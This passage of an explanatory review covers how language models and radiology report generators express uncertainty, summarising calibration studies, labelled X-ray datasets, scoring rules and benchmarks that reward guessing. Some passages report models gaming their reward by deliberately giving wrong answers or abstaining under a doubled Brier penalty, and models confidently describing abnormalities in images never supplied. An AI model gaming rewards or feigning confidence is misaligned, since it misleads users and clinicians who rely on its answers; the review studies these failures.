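| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

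The correction greatly improved calibration where it was poor, but made it very slightly worse where it was already good. Older methods that adjust numbers did about as well, but changing phrases has the advantage of keeping the output readable to people.

The TruthfulQA results look less impressive when judged by Brier score. After correction, all three models scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.22 or 0.23 a model would have scored by stating its overall accuracy for every answer. The models answered only 33% to 35% of these questions correctly. The corrected phrases therefore reflected that the models were usually wrong, but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

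All three models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. Equivalent figures for newer models are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through developers' public reports on nine more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

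The low starting errors on SciQ also depend on whose definitions the researchers used. GPT-4o supplied both the 12 phrases and their curves, and Wang's team judged Claude and Gemini by GPT-4o's definitions too. In a separate comparison, the team replaced these with curves from a social media survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates:

| Source of the curves | ECE on SciQ | ECE on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
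| GPT-4o | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| Survey of people | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.37 to 0.44 |

Wang's team concludes that letting a model rely on its own understanding of the phrases works better, which is true if the aim is a low ECE. But a person who reads "highly likely" will interpret it as people do, so the second row is more relevant to that reader. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the survey apparently covered a different list of phrases, and wider curves raise the score even when the speaker is accurate.

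The choice of definitions also affects whether models should use words or numbers. When the models stated probabilities instead of phrases, their uncorrected ECE was 0.18 to 0.24 on SciQ and 0.42 to 0.52 on TruthfulQA, much worse than the ECE for phrases under GPT-4o's definitions. Under the human definitions, phrases were no better than probabilities on SciQ and kept only some of their advantage on TruthfulQA.

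### Whose meaning should count?

Later researchers have studied both what such phrases mean when a model uses them and what human readers take them to mean. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the phrases in a model's answers and adjusted the value of each until the values best predicted which answers were right. Because some phrases are rare, they also pulled phrases with similar wording towards similar values.

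For GPT-4o on SciQ, the learned value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in ratings by people. For "almost certain", it was 0.677, compared with 0.92. On a set of school maths problems, using the human ratings to separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones worked worse than chance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.41. Using the learned values raised the AUC to about 0.6.

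The value 0.355 can't be taken as a literal success rate. The learned value for plain "likely" was 0.000, which would mean GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word, on a test where it usually gets about 70% of the questions right. The published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same value, so the values may be rescaled scores or depend on very few answers. The study is better evidence that human definitions can mislead than of what GPT-4o's phrases mean.

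The learned values also solve a different problem from Wang's. A computer could use them to decide which of a model's answers to check, since it can look up what "very likely" has meant in the past. A person reading the answer doesn't have those values, so either the words have to change or someone has to translate them.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers with different expressions of confidence and give a lower and an upper limit for how sure the AI seemed to be. Each of the 560 answers received 7 to 10 usable ratings, to which the researchers fitted a beta distribution. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest expressions as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers rated strong expressions as less confident.

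A model wrote different expressions for each language, so some of the variation may come from the expressions rather than the readers. Even so, a developer can't assume that English curves will work after translation. Terranova and colleagues also found that models' phrases were better calibrated than their stated numbers, this time using meanings supplied by human readers. This gives some support to the advantage for phrases that Wang's team found.

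### Scoring whole statements

Wang's method also treats a phrase as if it meant the same thing in every sentence. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives a counterexample: "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" use the same hedge but convey different degrees of certainty. A sentence can also contain several hedges.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, make this criticism of Wang's team and offer an alternative. They score the confidence of a whole answer, correct the score using the model's past accuracy, and look up hedges whose curves are close to the corrected one. Another language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. In tests on five models and three sets of questions, the method reduced the generalised ECE devised by Wang's team by up to 58%. It also worked better than simply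 telling the model to hedge.

This approach can also identify which answers to reword. In its most successful version, the model answers each question 20 times, and the system measures how many answers agree. The system can then soften "likely" only where the answers conflict, whereas Wang's substitutions depend only on the phrase. The drawback is the extra computation needed to answer every question 20 times.

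In these tests, three small language models rated how confident each answer sounded. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a set of human ratings, but people didn't judge the rewritten answers. Whether the improvement holds for human readers therefore depends on how closely their ratings would match the models'.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a score, Faithfulness Divergence, that measures how surprised readers should be when they learn whether a statement was true. Lower scores are better. A confident but wrong statement gets a heavy penalty if readers agree on how confident it sounded, and a lighter one if they disagree. In one comparison, wrong answers that clearly sounded confident scored 2.93, while wrong answers that sounded fairly confident but drew widely varying ratings scored 0.49. Training a model on this score alone could therefore reward it for using phrases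 that readers interpret differently.

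## What does an AI system learn from radiologists' hedges?

A model can pick up hedges even if nobody scores them, because developers train many medical AI systems on old hospital reports. An image classifier, which gives a probability for each disease, needs labels such as "pneumonia: yes", so someone has to decide how to label "possible pneumonia". A report generator, which writes a radiology report from an image, learns to write like the radiologists, including their hedges. Either way, a radiologist's doubt about one patient becomes part of what the model learns to treat as correct.

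### Labels from hedged reports

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released *CheXpert* (2019), a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. They labelled the X-rays with a program that searched the impression of each original report for 14 observations, most of them diseases or signs of disease. It marked each observation as positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank if the report didn't mention it. Researchers were still training classifiers on these labels years later, for example in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025).

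The program followed hand-written rules. It searched for hedges, then negations, then hedges again, and counted any mention that matched no rule as positive. The first search caught phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung). A negation rule would have marked "exclude pneumothorax" as absent, so the program had to recognise "cannot exclude" first.

The uncertain label covered both "may represent" and "cannot exclude", although doctors take the first to mean that a finding is more likely. It also covered "heart size is stable", which expresses no doubt but leaves out whether the heart was large or normal to begin with.

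Uncertain labels were also common. Pneumonia had 15,658 uncertain labels and only 4,576 positive ones, so a developer who discarded the uncertain ones would lose more than three quarters of the reports that raised the possibility of pneumonia. Irvin's team tried five ways of handling uncertain labels and tested the resulting classifiers on 200 patients' X-rays, which three radiologists had labelled from the images. The table gives the AUC for three of the observations, including consolidation, which is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material.

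| Treatment of uncertain labels in training | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Count them as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count them as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replace them with an earlier model's predictions | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Make "uncertain" a third possible answer | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No method of handling uncertain labels was best for every finding. For atelectasis, counting them as present worked significantly better than counting them as absent. For consolidation, counting them as present gave the lowest score, though the difference could be due to chance.

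Irvin and colleagues offer a good explanation. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marked both as uncertain. When radiologists reviewed such images for the study, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not, so no single probability for the hedge could suit both conditions. This fits the later finding from Boston that radiologists were underconfident about atelectasis.

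The classifier with "uncertain" as a third answer learned which images had made radiologists hedge, but its final output omitted this information. Irvin's team calculated the probability of disease from the positive and negative scores alone. An X-ray that scored 10% positive, 10% negative and 80% uncertain would therefore get a 50% probability of disease, the same as one that scored 45%, 45% and 10%.

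Researchers later trained a model to learn the conversion from examples. The labeller in *VisualCheXbert* (2021) predicts from a report what radiologists would see in the X-ray itself. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021), it had an average F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no missed findings and no false alarms. The best alternative, which counted every uncertain label the same way, scored 0.55. Better treatment of hedges explains only part of the improvement, because the labeller also learned that a report of one condition often implies a broader one.

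### From phrases to probabilities

In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues describe Lunguage++, a dataset that gives each hedged finding its own probability. They started with 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which 2,066 findings were already labeled "tentative". Google's Gemini extracted the hedges that applied to each finding, and 42 phrases appeared at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).

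To rank the 42 phrases, four language models each compared all 861 possible pairs ten times, using different example sentences with the name of the finding hidden. In each comparison, the model chose the sentence that expressed more certainty that the finding was present. TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, then converted the 34,440 results into ratings. Each phrase started at 25, gained points when its sentence was chosen and lost points when it wasn't, with larger changes for unexpected results. "Most likely" had the highest final rating, 43.44, and "less likely" had the lowest, 7.07.

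The models then ranked each of the 2,066 findings by comparing its sentence with sentences containing phrases of similar rating until its rank settled. Two sentences that both contain "probably" could therefore get different ratings if the rest of the wording differed.

To turn ratings into probabilities, two radiologists read ten sentences containing "most likely" and ten containing "less likely", and judged how probable each finding was. Their averages were 83.9% and 17.0%. These two anchor points fix an S-shaped curve:

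probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.089 × (rating − 24.89)))

A sentence with a rating of 35, for example, gets a probability of 71%.

Rabaey and colleagues asked two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners to check the ranking. Each of the six saw 50 pairs of phrases and chose the more certain phrase in each pair. They agreed with the ranking for 66% to 86% of the pairs, with an average of 78%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is decent evidence that the order is roughly right.

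The six physicians agreed with the ranking 78% of the time, but that doesn't validate the probabilities. If the two radiologists had put the anchors at 95% and 5%, the sentence rated 35 would have a probability of 83% instead of 71%, and the physicians' agreement with the ranking would be the same. Another pair of radiologists might well have chosen different anchors, given how widely doctors varied in the surveys. The researchers accept that two radiologists are too few to capture this variation.

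Nobody compared the probabilities with CT scans or final diagnoses either. A value of 71% is an estimate of how certain a sentence sounds, which can differ a good deal from how often the finding is present, as "atelectasis versus consolidation" showed.

Lunguage++ also adds findings that radiologists left out. If a report mentions congestive heart failure with a probability of 80%, the dataset adds an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, each also at 80%. Such rules added 4,761 findings, about a third as many as the original reports contained. But if 85% of patients with heart failure had an enlarged heart, heart failure would contribute only 68 percentage points (0.80 × 0.85) to the probability of an enlarged heart. The rest would depend on how common enlarged hearts are in similar patients without heart failure. Rabaey's team acknowledges that giving every added finding the same probability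 is a simplification.

### Grading reports on pulmonary embolism

*Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PECertainty, a model that reads the impression of a CT report and classifies it as definitely negative, probable or definitely positive for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The model can detect doubt that a list of hedges would miss. "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level" contains no word like "possible", but the radiologist's finding covers only the larger arteries.

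Three radiologists graded 173 reports with good agreement (average kappa 0.84). The researchers trained PECertainty on 138 of them, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.92 on the other 35. Only six of those 35 were in the "probable" group, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model handles hedged reports.

A second hospital provided a better test, with 64 hedged reports among 420. The model found half of the hedged reports. It classified about 90% of all the reports correctly, but a program that labeled every report definite would have classified about 85% correctly. Liu's team also found a clearly positive report that the model had classified as definitely negative, and concluded that nobody should rule out an embolism from the model's output alone.

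The "probable" group also mixes reports that lean towards an embolism with reports that lean against one, because there were too few of each to train on separately. A defect that "may represent an embolus" therefore receives the same grade as a slightly blurred scan with no visible clot. The model could still help flag vague reports before radiologists sign them. It can't show whether a radiologist's doubt was justified, because it learned from radiologists' judgements of the wording, not from whether the patients had clots.

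### Do hedged readings disagree more often?

If radiologists hedge mostly when they are likely to be wrong, their hedges are worth imitating. *CheXthought* offers a rough test of this. Sharma and colleagues had 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries explain their reasoning aloud as they read chest X-rays. Of the resulting records, 61% contained a hedge, and 54.3% were consistent, meaning that the reader either was confident and agreed with the original report or hedged and disagreed with it.

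The study's other figures make it possible to work out all four combinations, assuming that it counted hedges in the same way throughout:

| | Agreed with the original report | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16% | 23% |
| Hedged | 23% | 38% |

Confident records agreed with the original report about 42% of the time, and hedged records about 37% of the time. Overall, 54.3% of records counted as consistent, barely more than the 52% or so expected if hedging had nothing to do with agreement. Experience made almost no difference. The rate was 54.1% for fully qualified radiologists and 53.6% for the most junior trainees.

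This shows that a hedge somewhere in a radiologist's spoken reasoning is a poor predictor of whether another radiologist reached the same conclusions. Hedges may still help predict whether the conclusions are correct, since the original report is one radiologist's opinion and may be wrong. Some of the agreement may be copying, because participants could open the original report after about two minutes and typically spent more than five on each X-ray. A hedge about an old rib fracture could also make an otherwise confident record count as hedged.

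Participants hedged in 84% of records on poor-quality X-rays and 44% of records on good ones. A model trained on these records could learn something about which images are hard to read.

### A report generator that overuses a few hedges

*UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report generator designed to look again at part of an X-ray when it is unsure. In the first of three training stages, the model learned to find the regions of an image that radiologists had hedged about. It was then trained on about 1,900 examples of written reasoning. Another language model had inserted hedges from a list of 12 into many of these examples, and each inserted hedge was followed by a second look at the region.

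The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote several reports for each image, and training favoured those that scored higher. The score rewarded the right format, agreement with the original report, consistent reasoning, and a match between the region the model looked at again and its description of that region. No part of the score depended on whether hedged findings turned out to be less reliable than confident ones.

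Here is how often two of the hedges occurred per thousand words:

| Phrase | Radiologists | Model after the second stage | Model after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appears" | 2.03 | 4.34 | 8.11 |
| "suggestive of" | 0.49 | 2.17 | 4.74 |

The final model used "appears" about once every 120 words, compared with once every 490 for radiologists, whose most common hedge was "likely". The overuse began with the worked examples, and the rewards then increased it. The instructions for inserting hedges may have contributed, since one of their sample sentences used "appears". The counts may include the model's reasoning as well as its reports, in which case the reports may hedge less than the table suggests.

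Rewarding the model for looking at the right region seems to have narrowed its hedging vocabulary further. A version trained without this reward used "could" and "possibly" more often than radiologists did, while the full model used them sparingly. Both versions still overused the top hedges, making them about as uninformative as a routine "cannot exclude".

The model's doubt was also not a very good guide to which X-rays it should look at again. By the researchers' standard, 35.0% of the test X-rays needed a second look. After the second stage, the model looked again at 25.5% of all X-rays and caught 25.6% of those that needed it, about the same as choosing at random. After reinforcement learning, it looked again at 51.6% and caught 64.3%, which is better than chance. However, an appendix gives the 51.6% figure as 74.5%, which would make the result worse than chance.

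A hedge can be mere style, as in an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success. The model's reasoning mentions a small mass beside the left lung that "appears to be consistent with a tumor", but neither the radiologist's report nor the model's final report mentions a mass. "Appears" made the statement sound careful, though the mass was probably not there. The researchers accept that hedges in reports are a coarse signal of uncertainty, and suggest using radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities instead.

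### Whose doubt is it?

When a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia", the phrase reflects what that person could tell from that image. A model that learns to write "possible" in the same places has learned which images make radiologists unsure, but it may make its own mistakes on other images. Confidence ratings from radiologists would be more precise than hedges, but they would still describe the radiologists' doubt rather than the model's.

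Suppose a fold of skin casts a line across a chest X-ray that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. Experienced radiologists nearly always recognise the fold and write "No pneumothorax", with no hedge. When the lung really has collapsed, they write "Pneumothorax", also with no hedge. Now suppose a model can't reliably tell the two apart:

| 100 X-rays with a line like this | Right | Wrong | Wording |
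|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 98 | 2 | Confident |
| Model that imitates them | 70 | 30 | Confident |

The model copies the radiologists' confident wording because almost none of the reports it learned from contained a hedge. Their confidence was justified, but the model makes far too many mistakes to write the same way. Training it on more reports like these might improve its diagnoses, but wouldn't teach it to hedge while it was still making these mistakes.

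Some of the model's uncertainty remains in the probabilities of what it might write. For one of these X-rays, it might have a 70% chance of writing "No pneumothorax" and a 30% chance of writing "Pneumothorax". If it wrote 20 reports, the disagreement between them would be obvious. But a doctor normally receives only one, and it sounds certain either way.

A model could also hedge far too much by copying radiologists' wording. For example, if it had learned from later CT scans to recognise a faint pattern that radiologists usually miss, it might be right 90% of the time about X-rays that they call "possible pneumonia".

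Some evidence suggests that people and models struggle with different images. In *CheXthought*, readers disagreed with one another 26.4% of the time about whether an X-ray was normal, while three AI models disagreed with human readings 44.1% of the time. For pneumonia, readers disagreed with one another 32.6% of the time, and the models disagreed with human readings 20.0% of the time. The human and AI figures come from different sets of X-rays, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the three tested. But if the pattern held, a model that copied radiologists' hedges would be too confident about whether an X-ray was normal and not confident enough about pneumonia.

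Sharma and colleagues tried to separate difficulty for people from difficulty for AI by training a model to predict both from the image. It predicted that readers would disagree with one another 36.0% of the time (the actual rate was 31.8%) and that AI models would disagree with the readers 35.1% of the time (the actual rate was 32.3%). These close averages don't show that the model can pick out the X-rays that are hard for people or for AI, because a model that predicted 36% for every X-ray would match the actual rates about as well.

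In a more extreme test, Sharma's team asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray without giving them one, and all four described abnormalities every time. Two of them had trained on the radiologists' spoken reasoning, including its hedges. Any radiologist would easily notice that the image was missing, so the training records presumably contained no examples of the right response.

Imitation works better when the same thing, such as blur, makes an image hard for both radiologists and the AI system. When researchers lowered the resolution of X-rays, a model trained on radiologists' reasoning and on where they were looking recognised the problem 90% of the time, up from 62% before this training. A version trained on the reasoning alone did so only 30% of the time, so copying what radiologists say about image quality was not enough.

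Radiologists also base their wording on things the image doesn't show. They may write "pneumonia" confidently because the request mentions a fever, or because an earlier scan showed the same shadow. A model that sees only the current X-ray would learn to be confident without the evidence that justified it. A model needs feedback on its own answers to learn to hedge where it is likely to be wrong. A report generator called ConRad was trained with such feedback.

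Radiologists also hedge out of habit or fear of lawsuits. The text of a report rarely shows which hedges these are, so a model that imitates reports will learn them along with the hedges that express real doubt.

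## How can a model be trained to state its own uncertainty?

Developers can train a model to hedge in the right places by giving it a score that depends on both its answers and its stated confidence. They have to choose this score carefully, because some natural choices teach a model to exaggerate its confidence, and others teach it to give wrong answers on purpose.

### Why honest confidence gets the best score

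Suppose a model is right about 70% of questions of a certain kind, and its cost for each answer is the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If the model states 0.7, each right answer costs it 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, so the average cost is (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. Any other number costs more:

| Stated confidence | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Average cost | Average cost without squaring |
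|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column shows that if the differences were not squared, the model would do best by claiming certainty, even though it is wrong 30% of the time.

If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the average Brier cost is:

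average cost = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on how reliable the answers are. The second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model can't improve its score by overstating or understating its confidence. This is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. At a confidence of 1.0, the penalty is infinite, so researchers usually keep confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

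### A report generator that rates its own reports

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, applied the logarithmic score to a report generator they call ConRad. It is a version of MedGemma, a small medical model that can interpret images. ConRad takes a patient's chest X-rays and the reason for the exam, writes the findings section, and adds a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward in its reinforcement learning is:

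reward = 100 × [s × log(c) + (1 − s) × log(1 − c)]

Here *c* is the stated confidence divided by 10, and *s* is the report's correctness as measured by GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to compare the generated report with the radiologist's original. GREEN scores range from 0 to 1 and are based on matching findings and clinically significant errors. If a report scores 0.3, the reward is highest when *c* is also 0.3.

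A second version of ConRad gives a confidence number after every sentence. Here *s* is 1 if the original report supports the sentence and 0 if not, and the reward is averaged over all sentences. In both versions, training applies only to the confidence numbers, because the researchers wanted to improve calibration without changing what the reports said.

They compared the whole-report version with six other ways to get a confidence estimate from MedGemma:

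| Method | ECE | Correlation with GREEN | Average GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 0.642 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
| Average probability of the words | 0.531 | 0.340 | 0.286 |
| Agreement between several reports | 0.436 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| Ask whether the report is true | 0.399 | 0.166 | 0.287 |
| Fine-tune on reports with their scores | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Small network that reads the model's internal state | 0.121 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
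| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

Without training in stating its confidence as a number, MedGemma was far too confident. Its reports scored 0.257 on average, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.642 implies an average stated confidence of about 0.9.

ConRad's ECE is much better, but a model that gave every report a confidence of 3 would have done even better, with an ECE of about 0.05, because the average report scored 0.252. The correlation of 0.431 is more important because it shows that ConRad's confidence ratings partly distinguish its better reports from its worse ones, which a constant 3 can't do.

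ConRad's lead over the small network is less clear, since the margins of error overlap for both ECE and correlation. The network also lets MedGemma write its report as usual. Asking MedGemma to state a confidence lowered its average GREEN score from 0.283 to 0.257 before any training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues think this happened because the request differs from what MedGemma saw in its original training. Training ConRad then made almost no further difference to the reports.

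The sentence version was harder to calibrate, with an ECE of 0.239, down from 0.438 for the untrained model. But its numbers do help to find mistakes:

| Sentences kept | Untrained: number kept | Untrained: supported | ConRad: number kept | ConRad: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

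ConRad rarely gives a sentence a confidence score of 10, and its 10s are more reliable than the untrained model's, which mean almost nothing. But more than a third of the sentences ConRad scored 10 still had no support in the original report, so it remains overconfident at the top of its scale. Deleting every sentence scored below 10 would also remove most of the correct content and lower the average GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097. The researchers therefore suggest flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist to check.

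ConRad did well on X-rays from a collection it hadn't trained on, where its ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model.

The human evaluation is less convincing. Three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The correlation between ConRad's confidence and a report's average rating was 0.268, up from 0.069 for the untrained model. The paper describes ConRad's scores as "well aligned with clinicians' judgment", but with only 50 reports, the true correlation could be from about 0 to 0.5. The correlation was only 0.103 on a stricter test of whether most raters accepted every sentence in the report.

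ConRad gives its uncertainty as numbers and doesn't adjust its wording to match. Its reports can still contain hedges that imitate radiologists' wording, so a doctor might read "possible pneumonia" with a confidence of 9 beside it. The 9 means that the radiologist's report probably supports the sentence, not that the patient probably has pneumonia. The score for the whole report is also easy to misread, because a 3 predicts a GREEN score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is correct.

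### Training answers and confidence together

An early example of this training is *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), by Lin, Hilton and Evans. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani, Puri and colleagues, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in a given answer, using the model's measured accuracy as the target. Later researchers used reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by several of the researchers who went on to develop ConRad, used the logarithmic score to train a model to state its confidence in short answers it had already given.

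A proper scoring rule can encourage a model to give wrong answers if the same reward also shapes the answers. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24 if it answers and accurately states a confidence of 0.6, but zero if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0.

Damani's team avoided this by giving the model one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier cost. A model that honestly states its chance of being right then earns, on average:

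p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average reward rises with *p*, so the model always benefits from giving a better answer. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models really do learn to give up. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the necessary information. These are the shares it got right:

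| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus Brier cost | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier cost | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier cost only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model's accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the formula predicts. It sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some users would prefer that to a guess, but the effect is hard to control. On one set of maths problems, the double penalty made almost no difference, and on another it cut accuracy to about zero even on easy problems. ConRad avoids this problem because its reward doesn't apply to the words of the report.

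With the balanced reward, Damani's team greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer similar questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. Training on right answers alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while the balanced reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. Asking the model trained on right answers alone to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its ECE to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

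On six other sets of questions, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, about half the untrained model's 0.40 but still poor. A developer therefore can't assume that a model calibrated on one kind of question will be calibrated on another. The trained model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it answered the same question several times. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning.

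Developers can also penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, whereas the Brier score penalizes them equally. Tan and colleagues designed rewards of this kind, and the trained models mostly leaned toward the error that was penalized less. Penalizing overconfidence more could be useful where a confident mistake is worse than a needless warning.

### Matching hedges to the model's own doubt

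All of these methods produce numbers, but most chatbot users read sentences. Unless a model is specially trained, the hedges in its sentences aren't very informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but using hedges to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUC of only 0.56, little better than chance.

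A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for instance by always writing "perhaps" when it is 80% sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 question sets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence.

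The confidence behind a given hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets. Most models seemed to keep their hedges in roughly the same order of strength across sets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

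In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to use hedges that match their uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how well each answer agreed with the other nine, and chose a hedge based on the level of agreement. For example, an answer with 55% to 70% agreement got "likely", and one with over 90% got "certain". Another model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these rewritten answers. Building this training data doesn't require knowing the right answers.

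One measure scores how well a model's hedges reflect how consistently it gives the same answer, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 means the two are unrelated. With training, OLMo2, a 13-billion-parameter model, improved from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. The same training would help a hypothetical model that confuses skin folds with collapsed lungs. If it wrote "No pneumothorax" 70% of the time when given the same X-ray, it would learn to call that answer "likely".

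But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to call it "certain". Eikema and colleagues accept that their method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong. A reward based on whether answers are right can correct this, at least on questions like those in the training set. Correcting hedges after training has a similar limit. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the result can only be as good as the confidence estimate behind it.

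The choice of phrases was also odd. The phrase for answers with 10% agreement or less was "impossible", and the trained OLMo2 used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers on the main test. Asked who directed a film, it might reply "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", where a person who didn't know would say so. Using "impossible" makes a strong claim that the person named did not direct the film, when the only evidence is that the model's answers were inconsistent.

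### Why models learn not to hedge

Fear of being blamed for a missed disease pushes radiologists to hedge, while many tests and reward systems push language models to answer confidently.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten popular tests and found that only one gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. On the others, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

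They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If models lost a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5, both below the 0 that a model would score by refusing to answer anything.

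A leaderboard of this kind can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. In one experiment, Kalai's team had models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%.

Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When they told four leading models about this penalty, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question.

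Human preferences add to the pressure against hedging. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with weakening phrases −1.86. Human raters also tended to reject hedged texts, though they didn't favour ones with added certainty. The hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, which weakens the evidence from human raters.

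*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on identical responses with different confidence scores attached. The models consistently preferred the higher scores, even for responses that people had rejected. Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The researchers significantly reduced the bias by adjusting the reward models.

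### What the scorer needs to know

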